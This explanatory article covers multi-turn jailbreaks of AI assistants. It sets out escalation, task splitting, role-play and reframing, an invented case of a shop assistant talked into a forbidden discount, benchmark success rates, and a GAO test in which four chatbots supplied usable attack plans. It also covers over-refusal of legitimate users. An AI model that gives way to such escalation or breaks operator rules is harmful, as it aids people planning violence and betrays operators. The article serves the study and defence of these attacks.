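# Multi-turn jailbreaks and long conversations: what they mean for AI assistants in real use

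## What is a multi-turn jailbreak?

A multi-turn jailbreak is a series of messages, each adapted to the replies before it, that gets an AI assistant to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. The word "jailbreak" alone covers any method with that result, including a single cleverly worded message. Conversations deserve separate treatment because most safety tests put one question to a model and judge one answer, while people use these products in conversations, where someone who is refused can ask again, approach the subject differently, or come back the next day.

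Such an assistant is built around a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. A deployed assistant is a language model that a company offers to the public or to customers as a product, together with written instructions, filters and account rules. Any of these can stop a harmful request, but they can also fail. According to *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from the US Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, no generative AI system now in use is immune to misuse, whatever its safeguards.

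### How the assistant produces each reply

The model starts fresh at each turn (one message from the user and the assistant's reply to it). The software gives it the whole conversation so far, and the model processes it again. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, calls the interface "stateless" for this reason, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the same word in its documentation. Both companies can also store the conversation on their servers, so that a customer's software sends only the newest message. The earlier text is still part of the input, and OpenAI bills for it at every turn.

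A conversation includes instructions from the operator, the business that runs the product. These instructions, which users normally do not see, might set a tone, limit the subjects or forbid certain actions. On its newer models, Anthropic also lets the operator add an instruction partway through the conversation, with the same authority as the opening ones. A user's request can conflict with the operator's instructions, so a developer needs an order of precedence. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions apply.

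At the tenth turn, the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's nine earlier messages, its own nine replies and the new message, and it writes a continuation of all that. By then, the operator's rule may be two lines in twenty pages. All of this text, plus the model's next reply, has to fit within the context window, which is the most text the model can handle in one request.

Safety training, which teaches a model what to refuse and how to respond to risk, acts at this step by making a refusal the likely continuation of certain inputs. The probability of a refusal therefore depends on the whole input, not only on the last message.

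Many products add classifiers, separate models that read messages or replies and flag or block those they judge harmful. What a classifier can catch depends on which parts of the conversation it reads. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, distinguish three types. An input classifier reads the user's message before the model answers. An output classifier reads only the reply. An exchange classifier reads the reply as the model writes it, along with the preceding conversation. Their testers got past the older pairing of input and output classifiers in two general ways. They scattered a request through innocent material so that the input classifier didn't recognise it, or they had the model answer in substitute terms that made sense only alongside the question, so that the output classifier missed the harm. Reading the whole exchange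 makes both methods harder, though it takes more computing.

Every filter also blocks some legitimate requests. Refusing or blocking a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and developers monitor it by measuring how often a safeguard is triggered by ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues report rates of 0.38 per cent for an earlier version of their system and 0.05 per cent, or five exchanges in ten thousand, for the newest. Some of those exchanges were presumably harmful, so the figure is an upper limit on how often the filter wrongly blocks an exchange. It also excludes legitimate requests that the model itself declines.

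### Message, conversation, memory, account

A safeguard may cover only a single message, or the whole conversation so far. Wider still, it may cover the memory that some products carry from one conversation to another, or the account, which links all of a user's conversations to one customer. What the safeguard misses depends on which of these it covers.

Memory and the conversation both let the assistant refer to something the user said before. The model receives the conversation verbatim and in full, as far as the context window allows, while memory contains only selected information. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* separates saved memories, which are details a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to keep, from chat history, which is information the product draws from past chats without preserving every detail. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* dates the chat-history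 part to an April 2025 update, and users can switch off either part. OpenAI later described a process called "dreaming", which curates these memories automatically in the background. With memory on, information from an earlier chat may shape a reply in a new conversation without appearing on the screen, and a filter that reads only the visible exchange would miss it.

Monitoring the whole account matters when a person spreads a project over many conversations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of safeguards for a model with unusually strong hacking abilities: the model's own refusals, classifiers, and detection after the event. The company says it improved how these safeguards handle context from several conversations, and that it applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk. It also warns that the checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate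 work. Account-level monitoring can still miss a person who opens a second account or divides the work between two companies' products.

### The general types

The most thorough attempt to classify these attacks is a review by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security). It covers 45 methods published by August 2026. To count as multi-turn in the review, a method must involve at least two messages from the attacker, with the model's replies, or coordinate several conversations towards one goal. A single message containing a made-up dialogue does not qualify.

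In gradual escalation, the person opens with a general, acceptable question and moves towards the forbidden content in small steps, each building on the model's last reply. The person can also split a task into parts that each have an innocent use, then combine the answers afterwards, possibly outside the product. With adopted roles, the person asks the assistant to play a character or accept a fictional setting in which its usual rules supposedly do not apply, and then stays inside the fiction. GAO notes that developers have blocked the best-known version of this, but that role-play can still succeed, particularly in combination with other techniques. In reframing, the person learns from a refusal and tries again with a different stated purpose or a different description of the same thing. Software can automate reframing, with one model proposing new wordings and another judging the results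 until something gets through.

Real attempts mix these types. Li and colleagues use a more abstract scheme that allows several labels per method, yet their two reviewers agreed at first on only 40 of the 45 methods. For a defender, the more useful part of the scheme is where each kind of attack becomes visible. Escalation is usually visible in the whole conversation, but a task split across separate conversations may not be visible in any of them, so a defender has to link the conversations to find it.

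### Why no single message need look harmful

A short follow-up message gets most of its meaning from what came before it. A user who asks for more detail on the second point types nothing objectionable, even when that point is sensitive, because the model supplied the sensitive words. A filter that looks for dangerous vocabulary in the user's messages will therefore find little.

The earlier text also changes how the model responds. *Crescendo* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025), a paper by two Microsoft researchers, shows this with a deliberately trivial task, getting Llama 2 70B, an older open model, to write a paragraph containing a swear word. After two milder preparatory questions, the model complied 99.9 per cent of the time. Compliance fell to 17.3 per cent without the opening question, and to below 1 per cent when the researchers kept both questions but worded the last request more directly.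 In a separate test, they added the sentences of a previously successful reply to the model's input one at a time, then removed the one that had most increased compliance. The success rate stayed high, so the effect came from the sentences together.

Russinovich and Salem compare this with the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. The comparison describes the pattern, but it need not imply anything humanlike inside the model. The original research paper attributes the behavior to language models' tendency to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they generated themselves.

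Li and colleagues found evidence that the deliberate arrangement of the steps in a multi-turn attack matters more than length in getting past a safeguard. They compared organised attacks with conversations of matched length and with matched numbers of queries. Long conversations can also go wrong when nobody is attacking, but that is a separate problem with its own evidence.

Innocent conversations also move from broad questions to specific ones, which makes multi-turn jailbreaks difficult for developers to guard against. A student might ask about a war and then about its weapons, or a nurse might ask about a class of medicines and then about a specific dose. A safeguard that treated every such conversation as an attack would refuse many people who had done nothing wrong.

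### An example from a shop

In an invented example, an online shop instructs its assistant never to grant a discount. A customer asks for ten per cent off an £80 order, and the assistant politely refuses. The customer then asks how the shop treats people whose parcels arrive late, and the assistant replies that the shop takes delays seriously and likes to put things right. The customer mentions a parcel that came four days late and asks what shops generally do about that. The assistant's list of usual gestures includes a 15 per cent reduction on the next order. The customer says that sounds fair and asks the assistant to go ahead, and the assistant confirms that the new total is £68.

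The customer's last message is simple agreement, and the assistant's last reply is a price. A filter that checked either one alone would not flag it. A classifier trained to recognise weapons or fraud would pass the entire conversation, because only this shop's instruction makes the outcome wrong. Spotting the breach requires reading the rule, the original price and the final reply together. The model had the rule and the original price in its input when it wrote that reply. But the input also contained its own earlier statement that the shop likes to put things right and its own list of suitable gestures, which made a price reduction a natural continuation.

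This customer used escalation and reframing, asking for the discount again as compensation. To split the request, the customer could have asked for free delivery first, then a free accessory, then a little off the total. To use role-play, they might have asked the assistant to answer as the shop's manager. The attempt could also extend beyond one conversation. If the product has memory, a stored note that the shop owes this customer a goodwill gesture could carry over into the next conversation, which would then start closer to the goal. If the customer does the same with every order, each conversation looks like one reasonable complaint, and the pattern is visible only in the account's history.

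### Counting successes, and the two studies of 2024

Researchers measure an attack's strength by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the forbidden help, as judged by the test's own grader. In Li and colleagues' formal definition of success for a single attack, the attacker has at most *N* turns, the grader gives the output a score *s*ₜ after each turn *t*, and the attack succeeds if *s*ₜ ≥ *τ* for some *t* ≤ *N*, where *τ* is the lowest score that counts as harmful help. One success at any turn is enough, so giving the same attacker more turns can raise the rate but never lower it.

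Success rates also depend heavily on whether researchers count attempts or tasks. For an automated version of their attack on GPT-4, over the same 50 tasks, Russinovich and Salem report both 56.2 per cent and 98 per cent. The lower figure is an average over attempts, and the higher one is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeded. Both are fair measures, but readers learn little from a headline that gives only one. Graders also make mistakes. In the Microsoft tests, the grader was GPT-4, which sometimes wrote that an output had completed the task but declined to record a success, on the grounds that doing so would break its own safety rules. The researchers added a second grading step to catch this.

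Two papers brought multi-turn jailbreaks to wide attention in 2024. In April, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) named gradual escalation Crescendo in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. They tested it by hand on leading models, including GPT-4, Gemini Ultra, Claude 3 and Llama 3, with at most four attempts per task, and it worked on nearly every task with every model. In August, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) published *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, a study from Scale AI. They took four defences that had held up well against automated single-message attacks and had experienced human testers attack them through an ordinary chat window. Up to three testers could try each task, with 30 minutes each, and human reviewers and then a GPT-4o grader checked each claimed success. On three of the defences, the testers' success rate was between 19.6 and 65.4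 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, whose developers had reported that no attack succeeded, the testers succeeded 70.4 per cent of the time. Of all the successes on these tasks, 91.62 per cent took more than one turn.

The Scale AI comparison does not isolate the effect of conversation, because the testers, unlike the automated attacks, were human as well as free to continue past one message. The Scale AI researchers propose limiting human testers to a single message to measure how much less often they succeed, but nobody ran that experiment with these testers. The testers also attacked only one small model, Llama 3 8B, with no separate classifier in front of it. Both papers describe models that developers have since superseded, so their percentages don't show how often these attacks succeed against a current assistant.

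## How often do models give way when the user keeps trying?

In May 2026, Cisco, a networking equipment company that also sells AI security products, published a comparison of 15 models. Multi-turn attacks succeeded 7.89 per cent of the time on the most resistant model and 88.30 per cent of the time on the least resistant. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) covers closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, which customers can use through an online interface but can't download. Most of these models are newer than those in the 2024 studies, though their developers have since released successors to many of them.

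### Cisco's test of 15 models

The researchers gave each model 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all, and measured the share that produced the forbidden output. They also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 466 attacks per model and 4.8 per conversation. The multi-turn rate is the share of attacks that succeeded. If the attacks within a conversation pursued the same goal, the share of conversations in which the attacker eventually succeeded would be higher than the published rate.

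| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
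| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

A buyer who relied on the single-prompt results would have misjudged several of these models. Single-prompt attacks succeeded about 34 per cent of the time on both Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, but over several turns Nova 2 Lite was the most resistant of the 15 models and Grok the least. Single-prompt and multi-turn success rates differed by more than 15 points on eight models, with the multi-turn rate higher on some and lower on others. Larger models did not always do better. Attacks succeeded about twice as often on GPT-5.4 as on its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18 per cent) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.61 per cent).

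With about 466 attacks per model, a rate near 12 per cent has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, and more if attacks in the same conversation tended to succeed or fail together. Eight of the models, including all five from Anthropic, had multi-turn rates between 7.89 and 16.20 per cent, so their order means little. The gap between that group and Gemini 3 Pro is far too large to be due to chance.

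Grok 4.1 Fast has a reasoning setting that makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. With reasoning on, the multi-turn rate fell by 44.83 points in an otherwise identical test, and the single-prompt rate fell by about 10 points. Grok's multi-turn rate was still the third-highest in the study. Conley and Chang did not investigate why the rates fell. The intermediate steps may let the model compare a request with its rules before it starts the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why the company's own reasoning models are resistant. Reasoning takes more computing and slows replies, so an operator might well turn it off to save money, and users would have no way of knowing.

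Attack success depended much less on the strategy than on the model. Cisco's five strategies are roughly the four general types described earlier, plus deliberate ambiguity. Average success rates across the models ranged from 20.04 per cent for escalation to 29.89 per cent for role-play. Within each strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by 79.51 to 89.25 percentage points.

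These rates do not estimate how often real users succeed. Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, to strain the safeguards. Conley and Chang also tested the models without the instructions, filters and other controls that a finished product adds. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) caution in *MT-JailBench* that results from closed models can reflect safeguards behind the interface, so some of the developers' own filters may still have been running. Chang says in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* that product guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it. That is plausible, but the study did not measure by how much they reduce it.

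Cisco also has a commercial interest in the findings. In the May report, Conley and Chang advise buyers to commission independent multi-turn tests where vendors don't publish results, and Cisco sells something close to that. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), an earlier Cisco study, used a tool from the company's own AI Defense product to test eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Help Net Security puts those models' multi-turn rates at two to ten times their single-prompt rates. In the May report, Conley and Chang don't explain how Cisco decided that an attack had succeeded, or how much of that work people checked. These are good reasons to compare the figures with other evidence, though they don't make the figures wrong.

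### Is it the conversation or the extra tries?

A single prompt has one chance to succeed, while a multi-turn attacker has several. Some of the rise in Cisco's table could therefore come from the number of chances, with the conversation itself adding nothing. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability that at least one succeeds is

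1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For Claude Opus 4.5, the chance *p* that a single attempt succeeds is 0.0219. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.9781⁵, or 10.5 per cent, close to the 11.16 per cent that Cisco measured. For GPT-5.4, *p* is 0.0274, which gives 24.3 per cent over ten attempts, compared with a measured 24.68 per cent. On these figures, someone who sent five or ten separate prompts, learning nothing from the replies, would do about as well as someone who built up a conversation. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) makes the same general point, that counting a success at any of *N* turns makes the result comparable to that of *N* single attempts.

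Cisco ran the same evaluation on every model, so if extra tries were the whole explanation, roughly the same number of tries should work in the formula for each one. The next table applies the formula more widely.

| Model | Calculated rate after five independent tries | Measured multi-turn rate | Tries needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 87.6% | 88.30% | 5.1 |
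| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.5% | 11.16% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.6% | 23.50% | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.2% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.0% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 74.6% | 43.47% | 2.1 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 99.4% | 28.87% | 0.3 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 87.5% | 7.89% | 0.2 |

For four models with very different levels of resistance, the formula works with between five and seven tries, which is a surprisingly good fit for something so simple. But it takes about ten tries for GPT-5.4 and two for Grok with reasoning on. The Nova models don't fit at all, because more tries can only raise the success rate under the formula, and Nova Lite's rate falls from 63.61 per cent to 28.87. Cisco's average of 4.8 attacks per conversation is not the *k* in the formula, even though it is close to five, because Cisco's rate is already a rate per attack.

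The formula assumes that the requests in both tests were equally hard, but Conley and Chang do not say whether they were the same requests. Many of the single prompts used ready-made manipulation templates, and the Nova models may be unusually weak against those but more resistant in ordinary conversation. An older study, *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), found that the same content could succeed or fail depending on whether it was sent in one message or several, and that protection against one form did not guarantee protection against the other. That finding makes Nova's results less strange, though it isn't possible to tell from Cisco's data which explanation is right.

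The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, and it can err in either direction if they aren't. It overstates the effect of repetition when some requests are much harder than others. Suppose one request in ten had a 21.9 per cent chance of working against Claude Opus 4.5 on each try, and the rest never worked. The average would still be 2.19 per cent, but five tries would succeed on 7.1 per cent of requests, and no number of tries could get past 10 per cent. If an attacker learns from each refusal, the formula understates the effect, because the fifth attempt is more likely to work than the first.

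*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (Wei, Lee and Erichson, 2026) allows a rough check of the independence assumption on newer models. The researchers ran two automated attacks for five turns on each of 159 harmful requests, then gave the failed attempts five more turns. On OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the first attack's success rate rose from 13.8 to 22.0 per cent, where two independent rounds would have produced 25.7. On Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, it rose from 46.5 to 54.7 per cent, where independence would have produced 71.4. The first attack fell short of the independent figure on all six models tested, while the second came within three points of it on five of the six. The extra turns raised success rates on every model, but usually by less than independence would predict. Continuing a conversation differs from starting afresh because the failed messages stay in the model's input, where they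 may make another refusal more likely.

The number of tries also varies widely between studies. *TRACE* (2026) describes common automated methods that allow three to six attempts at each request, some with up to ten turns per attempt. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this by running five published attacks under two budgets. The generous budget followed each attack's original design, with up to 50 messages to the model. The restricted one allowed at most ten messages, with no starting over. On GPT-5, the success rate of an attack that repeatedly backs up when it meets resistance fell from 81.1 per cent under the generous budget to 45.9 per cent under the restricted one. The rate for gradual escalation was almost the same under both, at 24.1 and 24.8 per cent. Much of the first attack's apparent strength therefore came from repeated tries, which did not help gradual escalation.

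Another experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closer to separating the two explanations. They took successful multi-turn attacks, removed the earliest messages and sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation, where the model wrote new replies. In two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough more than half of the time. Longer attacks needed about half of their messages on average to be equally successful.

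Where the last message worked alone, the conversation had mainly helped to find it, and repeated single attempts could in principle have found it too. If some of the earlier messages were still needed, the accumulated text must have contributed, as sentences from the model's own replies did in Russinovich and Salem's experiments. Li and colleagues also found that organised attacks worked better than mere repetition when the numbers of queries were matched. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), which covers unwanted behaviour more broadly, found that the advantage of several turns over one depended on the task and the model, although later turns always exposed some new failures.

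Extra tries probably explain much of the rise on models such as Claude Opus 4.5, but they can't explain the whole pattern. A cleaner test would give single-message and multi-turn attackers the same requests, number of messages and grader. Whether the rise comes from extra tries or accumulated context matters less to someone assessing a product than to researchers, because a real user who is refused can both try again and build on the reply. It matters more when choosing a defence, since limiting repeated attempts would help against extra tries, but countering accumulated context requires a safeguard that reads the conversation.

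### What an attack success rate can show

The grader can change a result as much as the attack does. Zhang and colleagues compared each attack's success rate under its own grader with its rate when three different graders all had to agree. On GPT-5, one attack's rate dropped from 71.1 to 12.0 per cent, although the model's replies were the same. The main reason is that many replies fall between refusal and full compliance, and a lenient grader counts these as successes while a strict one doesn't. For example, a model may decline the final request after giving useful background, or it may answer at length without providing what the attacker wanted.

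With the restricted budget and all three graders combined, the success rate of the attack that had started at 81.1 per cent on GPT-5 fell to 11.3 per cent, or from about four in five to one in nine. The most successful of the five attacks reached 25.2 per cent. The 81.1 and 11.3 per cent figures both depend on the requests used, the amount of persistence and the definition of success, so neither is the model's "true" rate. Readers can learn very little from a percentage published without those details.

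The requests differ in seriousness too. Among Cisco's single prompts, the content types with the highest success rates were hate speech (27.53 per cent), profanity (26.46 per cent) and specialised advice (23.18 per cent). The overall rate counts a swear word the same as a piece of dangerous technical guidance. In the multi-turn results, most models faced only five attacks per category, so one more success raises a category's rate by 20 percentage points. Conley and Chang warn against treating these category rates as a model's real level of risk. A business that cares about one kind of harm would need a larger test of that kind.

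An attack can fail even when the safeguards didn't work. Cisco recorded only whether the attacker's objective was met, so a small model that wasn't capable enough to produce the forbidden content would score as well as one that refused. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano did better than the full model, though the study provides no way to check. A successful attack can also produce a reply that satisfies a grader but is inaccurate, or that tells the person nothing a web search wouldn't. Attack success rates therefore don't measure uplift, which is how much more someone can do with the assistant than without it.

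Such a rate works well for comparing models, settings or versions under identical conditions. The Grok result is useful because Cisco changed one setting, kept the rest of the test constant and saw a very large difference. Conley and Chang recommend that developers publish results by attack strategy with every release and that buyers review any model whose single-prompt and multi-turn rates are more than 15 points apart. The second rule is less useful than it looks because it measures the gap between the two rates, not the level of exposure. It would flag Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate in the study, and pass Claude Opus 4.6, which had twice that rate.

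### Cisco's test on biological questions

In July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported on a second Cisco test, which asked about biology that could help someone build a weapon. According to Digital Trends' summary of the investigation, *Experts find it’s easy to manipulate AI chatbots*, Cisco's researchers got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation, and obtained potentially dangerous answers. The Journal reported Chang's view that a user who persists long enough can get past any model's protections.

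The result shows that the safeguards failed at least once on each of three leading assistants, in one of the areas their developers guard most closely. It does not show how often they fail, because Digital Trends gives neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, and "within five turns" describes only the length of successful conversations. The article also does not explain how Cisco judged the answers. The finding is alarming if the researchers succeeded in their first conversation with each assistant, but if they needed hundreds, it is closer to what the formula above would predict for any imperfect safeguard.

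The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* gives success rates of 8 to 88 per cent for the biology test. Those rates and the 15 models match the May study, which covered topics from profanity to violence, so the rates are not a good estimate of the chance of getting help with a biological weapon.

### What developers report for newer models

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the documents that describe how they tested a new model. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used automated multi-turn attackers. The score depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, because a model given *n* attempts passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*. Grading also takes into account whether a reply could meaningfully help with a harmful request, so a harmless answer to a forbidden question lowers the score only slightly.

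This method measures directly what the formula can only estimate, and it sets a demanding standard. If each attack had a 1 per cent chance of success and attempts were independent, the model would withstand all of 50 attacks about 61 per cent of the time, and all of 100 attacks only 37 per cent. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of Astra's training and used quite different ones instead, so the improvement is some evidence that the model learned more than how to resist familiar attacks.

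The same card describes a test closer to ordinary use, made up of difficult conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically no single message reveals what the person intends, although the whole conversation can. OpenAI reports significant gains on this test too. It made the examples hard on purpose, and says that error rates on its challenging test sets do not represent normal traffic. Like Cisco's tests, the jailbreak tests left out the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the finished product, so they measure only the model.

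In its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI does not present this as a multi-turn result, and the refusal rate can't be compared with Cisco's percentages because the attacks and requests are different. The difference between the two OpenAI models suggests that a figure for one model goes out of date quickly.

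Anthropic describes its recent multi-turn results mostly in words. It reports in the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model's multi-turn behaviour was in line with that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8, although some replies about reducing harm were longer and more detailed than desirable. On a new set of conversations about election integrity, Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses. A month earlier, in the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said it was updating its multi-turn tests to keep up with changing threats. The updates make the tests more relevant, but scores may not be comparable from one card to the next.

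The Opus 5 card also reports tests of the model through the programming interface with no operator instructions, and with the safety instructions that Anthropic uses on claude.ai, its own chat site. The instructions improved the handling of harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. A business that builds on the programming interface does not get that improvement unless it writes comparable instructions.

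Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single underlying model released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has a different level of protection. An attack success rate for the underlying model would not apply to either form without further testing.

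## Do finished chatbots give usable help to someone planning harm?

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and asked for help with planning attacks. All four assistants resisted at some point but still gave information that an attacker could use. GAO published the results on 18 November in *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026). It tested the products as customers get them, while Cisco's May study tested models without the instructions and filters that a finished product adds.

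### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercially available AI. With advice from experts, GAO chose two scenarios: an attacker who wants to kill or injure many people with an explosive device, and one who wants to damage the economy by attacking the power grid. GAO identified the four most-used assistants in April 2026 from usage statistics, then randomly assigned two to each scenario. The published results call them Platforms A to D, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers. GAO also withheld its prompts.

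The developers did not know about the test while it was under way, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, all consumer models available that spring. It also says the investigators' methods included role-play and gradual escalation, both described earlier. GAO describes its methods only as common, so a user without special training could probably have used them.

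The assistants' behavior was more complicated than in many press accounts, which have them refusing at first and then giving in. Both assistants in the explosives scenario did refuse at first, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. In the grid scenario, one assistant refused to give a particular kind of detail and later gave it, and both removed some information after the investigators had received it. The auditors couldn't tell whether these removals were a safety measure or a fault, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

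Removing an answer does little once the user has read or copied it. Suspending the account is more effective because it interrupts, at least for a while, any project that still needs follow-up questions.

Each test took less than 12 hours. GAO notes that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so the figure is not an estimate of how long a typical attacker would need. The agency ran only one test per product. If such attempts succeeded half the time, all four tests would succeed only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴ = 0.0625). Four successes out of four therefore make it unlikely that such attempts usually fail across these products as a group. They are much weaker evidence about any one product, because a single success is compatible with almost any success rate above zero.

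### How good was the information?

GAO checked the answers through its own research, surveillance of the places concerned and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, the agency's director of IT and cybersecurity audits, told Cybernews that investigators showed a bomb squad commander the instructions for an explosive device, and the commander judged that the device would work (*Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*). Walsh said in a GAO video, reported on by FedScoop, that other experts concluded the grid attacks would have had an effect.

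The answers also contained mistakes. IBTimes UK mentions a proposed date that didn't match any scheduled event, inaccurate maps, and physical barriers an assistant overlooked. Walsh told Cybernews that the grid plans had some problems but that the explosives plans were free of hallucinations, which are false statements a language model makes up. The wrong date doesn't fit that account, because GAO's table of results lists exact dates only for the two explosives plans. Walsh may have been thinking only of the technical instructions. The absence of errors there is the more worrying result, because a beginner can't easily find mistakes in technical instructions, while anyone can check a date.

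GAO called the plans "largely viable", but it was judging the information and did not claim that an attack would have succeeded. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that, in GAO's view, success would depend on circumstances beyond what the assistants supplied. The investigators did not try out every instruction, and they changed some of their checks for safety. The experts therefore worked mostly from the written plans, which is the only responsible way to judge them but leaves out the practical difficulties that defeat many real projects.

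According to MeriTalk, the investigators put the plans together from the assistants' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that GAO's report didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added, and asked GAO to clarify where the details came from. GAO pointed to further information in its methodology and maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. OpenAI and GAO can both be right, because an assistant can contribute something useful to a plan that a less experienced person would have failed to complete.

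### The companies' other objections

Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. In a letter quoted in CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026), the company said it took the finding seriously but could not verify it. It also asked for more detail so it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO kept its methods secret, which protects the public from imitators but means outsiders have to trust the agency's description.

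Anthropic also argued that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and did not allow comparisons between products. MeriTalk reports that GAO agreed with all three points. The four assistants therefore can't be ranked, especially since two faced a different task from the other two. These limits don't weaken GAO's main finding, because one success is enough to show that something is possible.

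All four companies said that their products had improved since the spring. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, listed changes to training, moderation and the model's default refusals, including refusals of requests that hide harmful intent. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. Some delay is hard to avoid in a careful public audit. GAO worked on this one from December 2025 to October 2026, tested partway through and published in November, after developers had released newer models. The audit is good evidence about the products of spring 2026, but claims that later models do better come mostly from the companies.

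OpenAI offered the most specific evidence of improvement. It sent the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies, and FedScoop reports that Astra refused the requests behind those three. IBTimes UK points out that nobody outside OpenAI has verified the test described in GAO's report.

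A replay also gives the newer model an easier test than GAO gave the older one. The investigators chose their requests in response to ChatGPT's replies, including its refusals. With Astra, they would have seen different refusals and tried something else. The replay shows that one sequence of requests that worked on the older model failed on Astra. To find out whether other sequences would work, OpenAI would have needed testers to adapt to Astra's replies for as long as GAO's investigators had adapted to ChatGPT's.

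OpenAI's numbers also show that how well a safeguard seems to work depends on what is counted. If the three unsatisfactory responses were among the 325, they made up just under 1 per cent of the total, and ChatGPT handled more than 99 per cent of the exchanges acceptably. But GAO was judging its work with ChatGPT as a single project, and it considered that project a success. Walsh described a similar disagreement with a company he did not name. Its representatives had gone through more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to safer alternatives. Walsh's reply, in the video, was "We got the nefarious information that we were after". Someone planning harm loses only an afternoon to two hundred refusals if a few useful answers come in between.

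SpaceXAI said it applies different moderation policies to different users and considers paid accounts in the United States, the kind GAO used, less risky than free or foreign ones. Grok might therefore have been stricter with an anonymous free user. This approach makes some sense because a paying customer leaves a trail that investigators can follow afterwards. But a monthly subscription is a small expense for a person preparing a serious attack, and someone who doesn't expect to escape may not care about the trail.

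### When testers hide nothing

Testers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that monitors online harm, and the broadcaster CNN got help from chatbots with little or no evasion, whereas GAO's investigators needed hours and some skill. In November and December 2025, the testers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks, according to GMA Network's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. Eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, with advice on targets and weapons.

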